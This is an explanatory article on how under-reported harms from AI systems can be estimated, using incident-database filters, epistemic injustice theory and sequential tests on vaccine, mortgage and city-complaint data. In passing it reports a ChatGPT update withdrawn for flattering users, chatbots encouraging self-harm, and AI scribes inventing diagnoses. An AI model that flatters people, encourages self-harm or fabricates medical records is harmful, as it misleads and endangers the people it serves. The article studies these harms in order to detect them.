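# Detecting AI Harms That Decision-Makers Are Structurally Unable to Observe

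## Why harms to some groups never reach the people in charge

Companies and governments use AI systems to score loan applicants, check benefit claims, rank job candidates and talk with the public. The people responsible for these systems learn about the harm they cause mostly from complaints, incident reports, news stories, lawsuits and monitoring figures. These sources cover some people's experiences well but barely include others'. Researchers looking for the unreported harms borrow methods from epidemiology, which has long had to estimate disease from incomplete reports, and ideas from philosophers who study why certain experiences go unheard.

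*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical harm of this kind. A credit-scoring model used outside the English-speaking world gives lower scores to everyone who lives in certain postcodes. The harm is spread thinly across many borrowers, none of whom can afford to fight it. No journalist writes about it, and the lender replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern. The example more or less has to be hypothetical, because any real case a researcher could cite would already have been noticed.

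### Unobserved, disregarded and unknowable harm

An oversight body is any group with the power to change or stop an AI system, such as a regulator, a company's safety team, a board, a legislature, or an agency that uses the system. In the credit example, the lender's risk committee and the banking regulator are both oversight bodies.

The affected population is everyone the system acts on, whether or not they use it or know about it. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, sorted the victims in 962 recorded AI incidents and found that only some were "users". Others were "participants", who encounter an AI system because they are doing something else, such as applying for a job, or members of the public, who encounter one while visiting a hospital or walking down a street and cannot opt out. The borrowers are participants because they encountered the model by applying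 for a loan.

A harm is structurally unobserved when it does not reach an oversight body through its ordinary information channels, however attentive the members are. The lender's committee might read every complaint carefully and still learn nothing about the postcodes, because nobody complained about them.

Harms that the people in charge cannot observe differ from harms they know about, or could easily learn about, and disregard. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) lists two injustices that involve such disregard. In wilful hermeneutical ignorance ("hermeneutical" means "related to interpretation"), powerful people choose not to know how marginalised people see things. In contributory injustice, they dismiss what marginalised people have to offer or force it into the dominant way of thinking. Better detection does little to prevent either. When a company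 already has the findings, as Facebook did with its internal research on Instagram and girls' mental health, the dispute is about what it did with them.

Some harms don't reach decision-makers because nobody could know about them yet. If years of talking to a companion chatbot in early childhood changed how people form friendships at thirty, no reporting channel could reveal that today.

Evidence of structurally unobserved harm exists, but it is held by people who cannot act on it or lies in data that nobody has examined. In *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, Milano and Prunkl discuss a US health-care algorithm that rated Black patients as being at lower risk than equally ill white patients. The algorithm used a year's health-care costs as a proxy for illness, but Black patients had used less health care because they had poorer access to it. Scientists, not patients,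 discovered the disparity while running routine statistical checks on data from a large hospital, and it became public in 2019.

If an agency declines to record claimants' ethnicity because the figures might embarrass it, it has chosen to make a harm unobservable. It seems right to call such a harm both unobserved and disregarded.

### Six filters between a harm and a public record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six successive filters that a harm must pass to enter an AI incident database, a public collection that volunteers or software compile mostly from news articles. The harm in the credit example fails nearly all of them.

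The first filter is detection, which requires someone to be able to notice that harm occurred. A borrower notices a refusal, but lenders also refuse people for good reasons, so one refusal does not look like a wrong. The second is attribution, which requires someone to recognise the harm as the failure of an AI system. The borrower may blame her income or the clerk instead. The third is recording, which requires someone to create a record that survives. When the lender retires the model, the old scores may be lost. The fourth is disclosure, which requires the record to reach someone willing to report it.

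For a harm to be captured, an incident database has to pick up the report. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, these databases rely on media coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies and users of AI. They may therefore miss a story in a provincial paper published in another language. The report also has to fall within the database's scope. Editors look for events, and a penalty that lowers thousands of credit scores by a few points over several years doesn't look much like an event.

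Mengesha and colleagues write that the biases at these stages "compound multiplicatively". To illustrate how fast with an invented example, suppose the same harm happens to 10,000 people in each of two groups, A and B. Every filter lets through 80% of the cases that reach it from group A and 40% of those from group B.

| Filter | Group A cases remaining | Group B cases remaining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
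| Detection | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2 |
| Attribution | 6,400 | 1,600 | 4 |
| Recording | 5,120 | 640 | 8 |
| Disclosure | 4,096 | 256 | 16 |
| Capture | 3,277 | 102 | 32 |
| Scope | 2,621 | 41 | 64 |

About 26% of group A's harms (0.8^6) reach the database, compared with about 0.4% of group B's (0.4^6). The twofold difference at each step becomes a 64-fold difference after six steps, so anyone who assumed the database was complete would conclude that the system was 64 times safer for group B.

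The arithmetic also shows why fixing one filter still leaves a large gap. If a campaign raised group B's rate at one filter from 40% to 80%, its 41 records would become 82, still a thirty-second of group A's total. If any filter lets nothing through, no records will reach the end, however much the other five improve. An oversight body that receives complaints directly does better because those complaints skip capture and scope, but the gap is already 16-fold by the disclosure stage.

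Real gaps probably don't grow this neatly. The group B harms that are detected may be the most serious ones, which are also more likely to pass the later filters. If so, the group's disadvantage would shrink at those filters. Nobody has measured the six rates for any AI system, so the 64 illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate.

### Why people stay silent

Many people do not know that an AI system had anything to do with them. In a survey of 3,513 UK residents for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 93% had heard of driverless cars and 90% of facial recognition in policing, but only 18% knew that AI is used for welfare benefits (Say, 2025, *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI*). In a 2025/26 survey by DSIT, the UK's technology department, 97% of adults were at least aware of AI, so general ignorance of AI does not explain the low figure. The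 18% describes the whole public, and benefit claimants may be better informed. But even claimants who know that agencies use such systems may not know whether one was used on their own claim.

Milano and Prunkl add that personalisation keeps people from discovering harms by comparing their experiences. Each person sees her own feed, prices and job advertisements and has little or no access to anyone else's, a condition they call epistemic fragmentation. A woman who sees only low-paid jobs advertised cannot tell whether everyone sees the same ones. She may understand what sex discrimination is and still never suspect that it explains the advertisements she sees. If an employer rejects her application and cites a missing qualification, she may accept that reason even where statistics on all the applicants would show it to be misleading.

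Others know that something is wrong but have no shared name for it. In *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) called this hermeneutical injustice, which she defined as having "some significant area of one's social experience obscured from collective understanding" because of a prejudice built into a society's shared concepts. Her best-known example is Carmita Wood, a university employee whom a male professor harassed before the term "sexual harassment" existed. Wood understood what had happened to her only after she spoke with Lin Farley, then director of Cornell's Women's Section, whose students had been comparing similar experiences in a seminar. The term came out of such discussions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker regards the injustice as "purely structural". No individual commits it, so an oversight body has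 no culprit to look for.

José Medina, Rebecca Mason and Kristie Dotson objected that Fricker's account requires a gap in understanding to be a gap for everybody, whereas marginalised communities often understand their situation very well but cannot get outsiders to understand it. Fricker replied that the shared stock of concepts contains only what nearly anyone can use and expect others to grasp, so a group can have a word for its experience that outsiders don't know. *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice* (Goetze, 2018) reviews the dispute and concludes that a person can suffer this injustice either because she cannot make sense of her experience or because she understands it but cannot make it intelligible to the person she needs to convince.

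An oversight body receives no complaint about a harm when the people who suffer it lack a concept for it. If only the officials lack the concept, a complaint does arrive, but someone files it under the nearest heading on the form. Rereading old complaints with the new concept in mind can uncover harms that were misfiled, but not those that were never reported.

AI systems may also widen the gap in concepts. A news feed can group users by computed similarities that match no social category, so people who are harmed as members of such a group have no name for it and no obvious way to find one another. Milano and Prunkl concede, however, that the internet has made it far easier for members of marginalised groups to meet. *Beyond Distributive Justice* (2026) similarly argues that targeted advertising can keep some audiences from seeing ideas they need to interpret their lives. The evidence for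 this is so far exploratory and comes from surveys that evaluated AIDS advertising.

Complaining can also be difficult or risky for the people harmed. The borrowers in the postcode example lacked the means to pursue a claim. A benefit claimant has to complain to the office that pays her rent, and a migrant without secure status has to give the state a name and address. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, raise the possibility that a badly balanced welfare system could deter people from applying because they fear being falsely accused of fraud. The system would never make a decision about those people, so a review of all its decisions would miss them.

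Some people cannot report harm themselves, however easy reporting is. If a monitor in a neonatal ward misreads a baby's breathing, a nurse or a parent has to notice. Older children can speak, but adults control most of the routes into a public record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 AI incidents involving children, and included only those that had become public through sources such as regulators, lawsuits, security disclosures or journalism. In one case, students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes. The app affected these girls even though they had never used it.

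Sexualisation was the most common specific harm to individual children, with 316 incidents in the collection. Jiao and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking of what hurts children most, because emotional dependence and subtle persuasion build up in private and seldom produce an event that anyone could report. Their codebook had a category for desensitisation, but they recorded no incidents under it.

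### Would seats for affected groups solve the problem?

If the channels fail, an oversight body could include the affected people in its discussions. Dong and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for doing so. They asked people in the US and the UK whether they would prefer a public servant or a faster but less accurate AI program to decide benefit claims, on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). Other participants predicted how the opposite group (claimants or non-claimants) would answer. In the UK study, which had 1,462 participants and paid a small bonus for accurate predictions, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the program by 4.2 points. Claimants misjudged non-claimants by 0.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

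Knowing claimants made no detectable difference to the non-claimants' error, and neither did having claimed other benefits in the past. This is a problem for any body that hopes to fill its "lived experience" seat with someone from a related group.

Polling the general public does not solve this problem. In the representative US sample, claimants made up about a fifth of respondents and rated the AI program on average 5.9 points lower than the rest did. The overall average was therefore only about 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average, but 4.7 points above the claimants'. In a preprint of the study, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), the researchers worried about well-meaning outsiders who speak up for claimants and unknowingly silence them.

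These gaps are small on a 100-point scale, and in the representative US sample claimants also misjudged non-claimants, by 4.8 points. The study also measured preferences, and a member may know exactly what claimants want from a system without knowing what it has been doing to them. This weakens the case for seats, because a handful of members cannot observe what thousands of people experience.

From April to August 2023, Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, an algorithm that helped officials decide which applications for social assistance needed further investigation. While developing it, the welfare department sought advice from the city's Participation Council, a body of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups, according to openresearch.amsterdam. The department also followed emerging best practice and spent heavily, yet officials found in the pilot that the system was still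 neither fair nor effective, according to an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, carried by the Pulitzer Center. Biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports. A bias of that sort is a difference between two rates, so the council's members could not have noticed it from their own experience, however well the city had chosen them. It becomes visible when somebody compares how the system treats women and men over a large number of applications.

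Defenders of representation can answer that members are valuable because they change which questions the body asks, even if they don't sense the pattern themselves. A claimant may know that people in her position often share an address with relatives, and ask whether the system treats shared addresses as suspicious. Her question can lead the body to count cases across thousands of files. Farley's seminar supports this reply, since a small group there produced a concept that let many other women recognise what had happened to them. But the women in the seminar were not members of an oversight body, and Milano and Prunkl observe that awareness of a problem may never reach the relevant decision-makers. A seat on the body is one way to bring that awareness to them.

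The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it supports using representation alongside measurement, not in place of it. It also leaves out infants and people who do not know they belong to the affected population, since neither group can send one of its own members. Representatives can also lose their seats, as happened when Amsterdam discontinued its Participation Council as of 2024.

### What it takes to count a harm

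To answer a question such as the one about shared addresses, an oversight body needs to know how many harmful events occurred in each group (the numerator) and how many people or occasions in that group could have produced one (the denominator). If a system wrongly flags 50 applications from shared addresses and 50 from other addresses, the numerators are the same. But if there were 500 applications from shared addresses and 1,000 from other addresses, the rates are 10% and 5%.

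Often the best denominator is exposure, which Mengesha and colleagues define as the opportunity for harm to occur: the number of decisions an agency makes, say, or of conversations a chatbot holds. They point out that a raw count of incidents mixes together three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that enter the record

A count can rise because more people use a system, because the system has become more dangerous, or because journalists have taken an interest, so the count alone is not enough to tell which.

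In their case study of chatbots and self-harm, they estimate that US users held about 4 million conversations in 2024 in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and about 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from roughly 2.4 million to 4 million. Total harm therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7, while the share of conversations with such harm fell from 60% to 33%. A search of one incident database found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise that doesn't reliably show either trend.

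The estimates rely on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT and assume that other chatbots behave similarly. They also treat users of all ages the same, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, so the average could improve while outcomes for teenagers got worse. An oversight body that wants to know about a particular group needs both the numerator and the denominator for that group.

Epidemiologists obtain the numerator either through passive surveillance, which means waiting for reports, or through active surveillance, which means looking for cases in a defined population, as the scientists did when they checked the hospital's data. Most contributors to the AI Incident Database work passively, submitting articles they happen to read. Some set up keyword alerts and searches, but these can only find harms that somebody has already written about. Active surveillance of the credit model would mean using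 the lender's file of all applicants to compare refusal rates by postcode among people with similar finances. This wouldn't depend on borrowers complaining, but somebody would have to think of comparing postcodes and obtain the file before the lender discarded it.

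## Inferring unequal harm from individual reports

A lender's file of all its applicants would show whether some groups fare worse than others, but the lender may refuse to share it. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an analyst can infer instead from reports that people submit themselves. The method needs a database of bad experiences with a single system, such as one bank's loan algorithm or one vaccine, so it does not work on AI incident databases, whose entries concern many systems.

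One report of a refused loan proves little, but several hundred may show that a bank treats some groups worse than others, if the analyst knows something about who reports.

### What a group's share of the reports reveals

The analyst starts with the reference population, which is everyone the system could have harmed, such as all the bank's applicants. She compares each group's share of the reports with its share of this population. If people under 25 make up 10% of applicants and file 20% of the reports, they are over-represented by a factor of 2.

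A group can be over-represented because it suffers more harm or because its members report more readily. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports divided by the number of harmful events. If the bank wrongly refuses 2,000 people and the database receives 400 reports, the ratio is 0.2. False reports count too, so the ratio can exceed 1.

For any group, and for the population as a whole, it follows that

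reports per person = rate of harm × report-to-incidence ratio

The analyst can divide the group's version of this equation by the population's. On the left she gets the group's reports per person relative to the average. This equals its over-representation, because a group whose members report twice as often as average supplies twice its expected share of the reports. On the right, the group's rate of harm divided by the population's is its relative risk. So

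over-representation = relative risk × (group's report-to-incidence ratio ÷ population's report-to-incidence ratio)

The analyst can observe the left-hand side but neither factor on the right, so she has to assume something about one factor to learn about the other. Dai and colleagues assume a limit on over-reporting. In their example, a group files at least 1.75 times its expected share of reports, and no group's report-to-incidence ratio is more than 25% above the population's. The group's relative risk is then at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, so it suffers harm at least 40% more often than average. If the group's ratio could be twice the population's, the lower bound would be 0.875, and she could not conclude that the group suffers more harm than average.

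Relative risk compares a group with the average, so it does not reveal harm that falls on everyone equally. If a benefits agency's software wrongly refuses 30% of claimants in every group, each group has a relative risk of 1.

### A harmed group that stays silent

Suppose a system harms one group at three times the average rate, but the group's report-to-incidence ratio is a quarter of the average. The group's over-representation is then 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. An invented population of 100,000 shows what the analyst would see, assuming all the reports are true.

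| | The group | Everyone else | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| People harmed | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Rate of harm | 6% | 1.6% | 2% |
| Reports | 30 | 370 | 400 |
| Report-to-incidence ratio | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.2 |
| Share of population | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Share of reports | 7.5% | 92.5% | 100% |

The analyst knows how many people are in each group and how many reports each group filed, but not how many people were harmed. On those figures, the group looks slightly safer than average, so she gets no warning. Collecting reports for longer does not help. If people keep behaving the same way, 4,000 reports will include about 300 from this group, and she will only become more certain that its share of reports is 7.5%.

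The test can confirm harm to groups that report it, but it cannot rule out harm to groups that don't. To rule out harm, the analyst would need a lower limit on the group's reporting. If she somehow knew that the group's ratio was at least a quarter of the average, an over-representation of 0.75 would mean that its relative risk was no more than 3. If the group might hardly report at all, its relative risk could be almost anything.

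However, a small change in reporting behaviour can substantially change a group's share of reports. If 21 more of the 600 harmed people had reported, the group would have filed 51 of 421 reports, or 1.2 times its expected share. A share well below expected is at least a reason to look further, because it means the group either suffers less harm or reports less of it.

Other data can sometimes distinguish these explanations. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) presents a method for estimating how much more common an underdiagnosed medical condition is in one group than in another, even when doctors miss it more often in some groups and its prevalence in each group is unknown. The method assumes that people with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition, regardless of group. When the researchers broke this assumption in a plausible way, the method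 underestimated the relative prevalence. To apply it to an AI system, an analyst would need facts about people who did not complain, in place of symptoms, and the operator usually holds those facts.

### Allowing for false reports

Anyone can write to an open database, so some reports will be mistaken and others may be invented. Dai and colleagues allow for this with two more quantities for each group: how often its harmed members report (the true-report rate) and how often its unharmed members do (the false-report rate). They express both as multiples of the average reporting rate in the population. Then

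over-representation = false-report rate + incidence × (true-report rate − false-report rate)

where incidence is the fraction of the group that suffered the harm. In their example, a group files 1.5 times its expected share of reports. Its unharmed members report as often as the average person, and its harmed members report twice as often. If nobody in the group had suffered harm, its over-representation would be 1, and if everybody had, it would be 2. Since 1.5 is halfway between, half the group must have suffered harm.

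In practice, the analyst knows neither rate, but the formula still helps her choose a threshold for raising an alarm. If she believes that the unharmed members of any group report at no more than twice the average rate, false reports alone cannot push a group past a threshold of 2. This works as long as harmed people report more readily than unharmed people.

The argument is more reliable against ordinary mistakes than against organised campaigns, which can push false reports past whatever limit the analyst assumed. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population and has filed 40 of 400 reports. If campaigners send 50 invented reports in its name, it will have 90 of 450, twice its expected share. False reports can also hide harm. If a group of the same size has filed 80 of 400 reports and outsiders send 400 invented ones, the group's share will fall from 20% to the expected 10%.

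Checking reports is the obvious defence against inaccurate ones. The US collects reports of possible vaccine side effects in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration run together. CDC staff reviewed 1,991 VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle (Oster, Shay and colleagues, 2022, *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US*). Of these, 1,626 met the case definition, 208 did not, and 157 lacked the information needed to decide. About 89% of the reports that the reviewers could classify met the definition.

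Hospitals already hold the blood tests and heart scans that confirm a case of myocarditis, but confirming that an algorithm wrongly refused someone a loan requires the lender's file, which outside analysts don't have.

Penalties are another defence against false reports. According to CDC's *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* page, staff may review reports that look fabricated before adding them to the database, and knowingly filing a false report is a federal crime. A similar law for reports about AI might deter campaigners, but it would presumably also deter some migrants and benefit claimants, who already have reasons to avoid giving the state their names, so these groups would report even less.

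### Testing while reports arrive

Reports come in one at a time, and an analyst who wants to catch a problem early will look at the data repeatedly. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable for this because every extra look raises the risk of a false alarm. Testing many groups at once raises it further. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which control that risk however often the analyst looks.

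The analyst first lists the groups, each group's share of the reference population, and the degree of over-representation that would worry her (the threshold, β). She also chooses the probability of a false alarm that she will tolerate across all the groups and the whole life of the database, which the paper sets at 10%. She then keeps a running measure of the evidence for each group, updates every measure whenever a report arrives, and flags a group when its evidence passes a critical level.

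The simpler version of the test counts each group's reports and raises an alarm when the count reaches a critical level. That level is the number of reports that would put the group exactly at the threshold, plus a margin for chance. As more reports come in, the margin shrinks as a proportion of the total. For example, with 29 groups under test and a threshold of 2, under the paper's formula a group with 10% of the population must supply 43 of the first 100 reports to raise an alarm, but only 275 of the first 1,000. A quicker variant uses a smaller margin, but its guarantee is only approximate, and the analyst has to wait for a minimum number of reports before trusting it.

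The other version, which they describe as betting-style, measures the evidence by how much money a gambler would have. She starts with £1 and bets against the claim that this group files no more than 20% of the reports. Each report from the group multiplies her money by 1.4, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If the group's true share is 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so she should not expect to gain. Ville's inequality implies that her chance of ever reaching £290 in such a game is at most 1 in 290.

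With 29 groups there are 29 gamblers, and the chance that any of them reaches £290 by luck is at most 29 in 290, or 10%. Dividing the permitted risk among the groups in this way is called a Bonferroni correction. In the actual test, the size of each bet changes as reports arrive, starting at zero and increasing once a group starts to exceed the threshold.

The correction requires few extra reports here because the gambler's money grows exponentially when she is right. If the group's true share is 40%, a gambler with the fixed bets above typically needs about 80 reports to reach £290. Doubling the number of groups to 58 would raise her target to £580, which would take about ten more reports.

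Small groups wait much longer. The table shows results for the same kind of bet, again with 29 groups and a threshold of 2, when the groups shown all file four times their expected share of reports.

| Share of population | Share of reports | Total reports before alarm (approx.) | Reports from the group (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 80 | 32 |
| 1% | 4% | 900 | 36 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 9,100 | 36 |

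The test needs a similar number of reports from each group, but smaller groups take far longer to supply them. If one person in a thousand speaks a language, the database might never contain enough reports from its speakers. An analyst could shorten the wait by combining small groups, but she would miss a harm that affects only one of them.

These guarantees apply to the group's share of reports, not its share of harm. They also assume that each report is an independent draw from the same pool, an assumption that a coordinated campaign would break. Dai and colleagues point out that other statistical models could replace it.

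### A replay on vaccine reports

By the time of the study, researchers knew that mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 raise the risk of myocarditis in young men, so Dai and colleagues could check how soon their tests would have detected the pattern. They ran the tests on the VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccine, in the order the reports arrived.

They defined 29 groups by age, by sex and by combinations of the two. They used CDC figures to work out each group's share of vaccinated people. The figures gave age and sex separately, so they estimated each combination's share by multiplying its age and sex shares. They started with a threshold of 2, which assumes that no group's false-report rate was more than twice the average reporting rate. They then repeated the tests at higher thresholds, which is statistically valid with this method. Every test flagged men aged 18–29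 before any other group.

| Threshold | Counting test (approximate) | Counting test (strict) | Betting-style test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 34 reports, 22 February 2021 | 69 reports, 28 March | 61 reports, 23 March |
| 2.5 | 49 reports, 10 March | 74 reports, 31 March | 69 reports, 28 March |
| 3.0 | 70 reports, 30 March | 111 reports, 20 April | 80 reports, 5 April |

The betting-style test flagged males aged 12–17 on 8 May, after 241 reports, at the threshold of 2. Regulators did not authorise the vaccine for children aged 12–15 until around that date.

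CDC's *COVID-19 VaST Work Group Report* (2021) records that on 17 May a group of safety experts concluded that the few cases so far had occurred mostly in adolescents and young adults, and more often in males. The group reached this conclusion almost eight weeks after the betting-style test would have flagged young men. CDC's advisory committee heard the evidence on 23 June.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the officials. The replay searched only for myocarditis, which an analyst would have known to choose because doctors had begun to publish individual cases. The experts also had to decide whether the vaccine was responsible, which they could not tell from a share of reports. Young men get myocarditis more often than most people, so they would have been somewhat over-represented even if the vaccine had been harmless. Using insurance claims from before the pandemic, Oster and colleagues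 estimated that men aged 18–24 would have about 1.8 cases per million in any seven days, the highest rate they calculated for any group. The case is convincing because the reported rate in the week after a second Pfizer dose was 52.4 per million, about 30 times the expected rate.

If disabled applicants report more rejections by an AI hiring program than other applicants do, human recruiters may also have rejected them more often. Only a comparison with the earlier process would show how much the program added to the disparity.

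The replay could not examine race or ethnicity, because the VAERS (2025) data guide lists fields for age, sex and state but not for either of those. CDC's own researchers had some of this information, which people could give voluntarily when they received the vaccine or filed the report. Oster and colleagues had it for 1,330 of the 1,626 confirmed cases, but they judged that too much was missing to calculate separate rates. If one ethnic group had faced a higher risk, neither analysis would have detected it. Testing for a higher risk in a group requires data on that group in both the reports and the population figures.

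Anyone who repeats the exercise will also have to deal with duplicates. The public VAERS files used to include only the first report about each case, but since May 2025 they have included later ones too. If doctors follow up some groups' cases more diligently than others', counting every report would make those groups look more at risk.

### A replay on mortgage refusals

Nobody collects reports from the public about a lender's algorithm the way VAERS does for vaccines, so Dai and colleagues simulated them using records of US mortgage applications from 2019, which lenders must disclose. Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner of the news outlet The Markup had already found racial disparities in these data that remained after accounting for applicants' finances.

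The experiment covered about 183,000 applicants at three of the largest lenders. Applicants counted as harmed if they were refused despite having low debts relative to their income, a ratio labeled "healthy" in the data. The researchers grouped applicants by combination of sex, race and age, and removed groups with less than 0.1% of applicants, which left 115. The complete records showed how often each group was harmed, but the tests used only the simulated reports.

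The researchers tried three assumptions about who reports. In the first, refused applicants with sounder finances report more often. The reporting rate falls in steps from 90% for those with a healthy ratio to 10% for those in the worst financial category. In the second, every refused applicant reports. The third reverses the first, so most reports come from people with heavy debts, whose refusals do not count as harm. The table gives the betting-style test's average results over 100 random orderings of the reports.

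| Who reports most | Reports before first alarm, threshold 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before first alarm, threshold 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| People with heavy debts | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

(With the threshold at 1.8 and mostly healthy applicants reporting, one of the 100 runs had still raised no alarm after 40,000 reports.)

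The flagged groups suffered more harm than average, even when most reports came from people who had not suffered it. This is better than the theory guarantees, because a threshold of 1.2 ensures a relative risk of 1.2 only if no group over-reports, and under the third assumption one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the population's. The approximate counting test was less reliable. Under the third assumption and a threshold of 1.6, it flagged groups after only 271 reports on average, but their average relative risk was just 1.05.

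Raising the threshold from 1.2 to 1.8 to guard against over-reporting made the betting-style test take 11 to 26 times as long. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low threshold and raising it later.

The experiment offers less reassurance about silent groups. In all three scenarios, refused applicants with equally healthy finances were equally likely to report, whatever their race, sex or age, so groups reported at different rates only because their finances differed. The experiment therefore did not test the case that produces an over-representation of 0.75, in which a group suffers more harm and its members also hesitate to report it. Earlier research had already found that reporting rates differ between real groups.

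The simulated applicants were also unusually likely to report harm. Even in the least favourable scenario, a tenth of those harmed reported it, and they could do so without knowing that an algorithm was involved or suspecting that the refusal was unfair.

### Tying reports to action

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how an organisation could use such a database. People affected by the system being evaluated, such as ChatGPT or one bank's loan algorithm, can report their experiences with it. An administrator collects the reports, combines them over time, and ensures that certain patterns in them lead to a particular response.

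In their loan example, a charity collects applicants' demographic details and claims of discrimination. If a test flags a group, the charity gathers evidence for a possible lawsuit. A chatbot company with its own reporting scheme might restore an earlier model when reports of dangerous behaviour accumulated, much as OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 after users complained online about its flattery. The researchers know of no public reporting scheme that meets their definition and covers an AI system in mainstream use.

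Existing complaint systems often don't combine reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the company, which has to respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but as far as Dai, Raji and colleagues know, such patterns have never prompted further enforcement or legislation. A borrower refused a loan because her postcode lowered her score would receive an explanation of her own refusal, but nobody would be responsible for noticing that her neighbours were refused too. VAERS staff, by contrast, look for vaccine side effects that people report unusually often.

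Who runs the scheme affects what it can find out and what it can change. A company that runs its own scheme knows when it altered the system and can fix it, but it can also ignore the findings or keep them private. An outside body can go to the press or to court, but it has little information beyond the reports, and many such projects close when their foundation funding ends. An organisation that buys the system, such as a hospital, cannot rewrite the software, but it can change how its staff use it and put pressure on the supplier.

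*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines a channel of this last kind in a large US hospital system. An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. Doctors there could comment on each draft in the app. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used the scribe in 50,123 appointments. They left 467 written comments, fewer than one for every hundred appointments, and 415 of the doctors left none.

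After setting aside 77 comments that did not concern safety, the researchers found that 72 of the remaining 390 described medication errors, such as misspelt drug names and wrong doses, and others described diagnoses that the scribe had invented. Another 67 comments concerned sleep medicine, but most of these seem to have come from a single specialist who commented often. If a test treated them as independent reports, the scribe could easily appear to be especially bad at sleep medicine. Counting each physician once would reduce this problem but leave fewer reports to analyse.

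Dai, Huang and colleagues warn that physicians may correct an error without reporting it, so their silence does not mean the notes were safe. The channel also took comments only from clinicians, although the errors were in patients' records. A patient whose notes list a condition she does not have could report it only if she read them, recognised the mistake and found somewhere else to complain.

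## Who does not report, and which groups the records leave out

A patient who never reads her notes adds nothing to a complaints database, and neither does a patient whose notes are accurate. A group may therefore file few reports because it has few problems or because few of its members report them, and the number of reports alone cannot show which. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg call this the benchmark problem. An analyst could distinguish the two cases if she knew each group's report-to-incidence ratio, but calculating it requires knowing how many harms went unreported.

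City governments have the same difficulty. New Yorkers report fallen trees, potholes and cold radiators through a service called 311, and the city relies on those reports to decide where to send inspectors. Researchers who study 311 have found several ways to estimate how many problems go unreported.

### What duplicate reports reveal

Several people often report the same fallen tree. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used these duplicate reports to separate how many problems occur from how readily people report them. The first report confirms that a problem exists, and the rate of later reports shows how quickly people in that area report it.

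Their model assumes that reports of a problem arrive independently and at a steady average rate until the city deals with it. Nobody knows when the tree fell, so the clock starts at the first report. It stops when the city inspects the tree or starts work on it, or after a fixed maximum such as 100 days. Then

reporting rate = later reports ÷ total time observed

and the average delay before a first report is 1 ÷ the reporting rate. The analyst must not choose the stopping time with hindsight. If she stopped every clock just before the second report, she would count no later reports anywhere.

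In an invented example, two neighbourhoods, Elm Park and Mill Lane, each have three fallen trees. The city counts further reports of each tree for 10 days after the first, giving 30 days of observation per neighbourhood. Elm Park's trees receive 3 further reports, a rate of 0.1 a day, so the average delay is 10 days. Mill Lane's receive 1, so the average delay is 30 days.

The chance that nobody reports a problem is e^(−rate × duration). For a problem that lasts 30 days, that is e^(−3), or 5%, in Elm Park and e^(−1), or 37%, in Mill Lane. If each neighbourhood had 100 such problems, the city would hear of about 95 in Elm Park and 63 in Mill Lane, and might conclude that Mill Lane had healthier trees. Dividing each count by the chance of a report (0.95 and 0.63) gives 100 for both.

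With only three trees each, the difference between 3 reports and 1 could easily be luck. Liu and colleagues had over 100,000 reports to New York's parks department about street trees, and over 900,000 to Chicago's transportation and water departments. Some neighbourhoods reported comparable problems three times as fast as others. The difference between whole boroughs of New York was smaller but still large.

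| Problem | Average delay before first report, Manhattan | Average delay, Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tree | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
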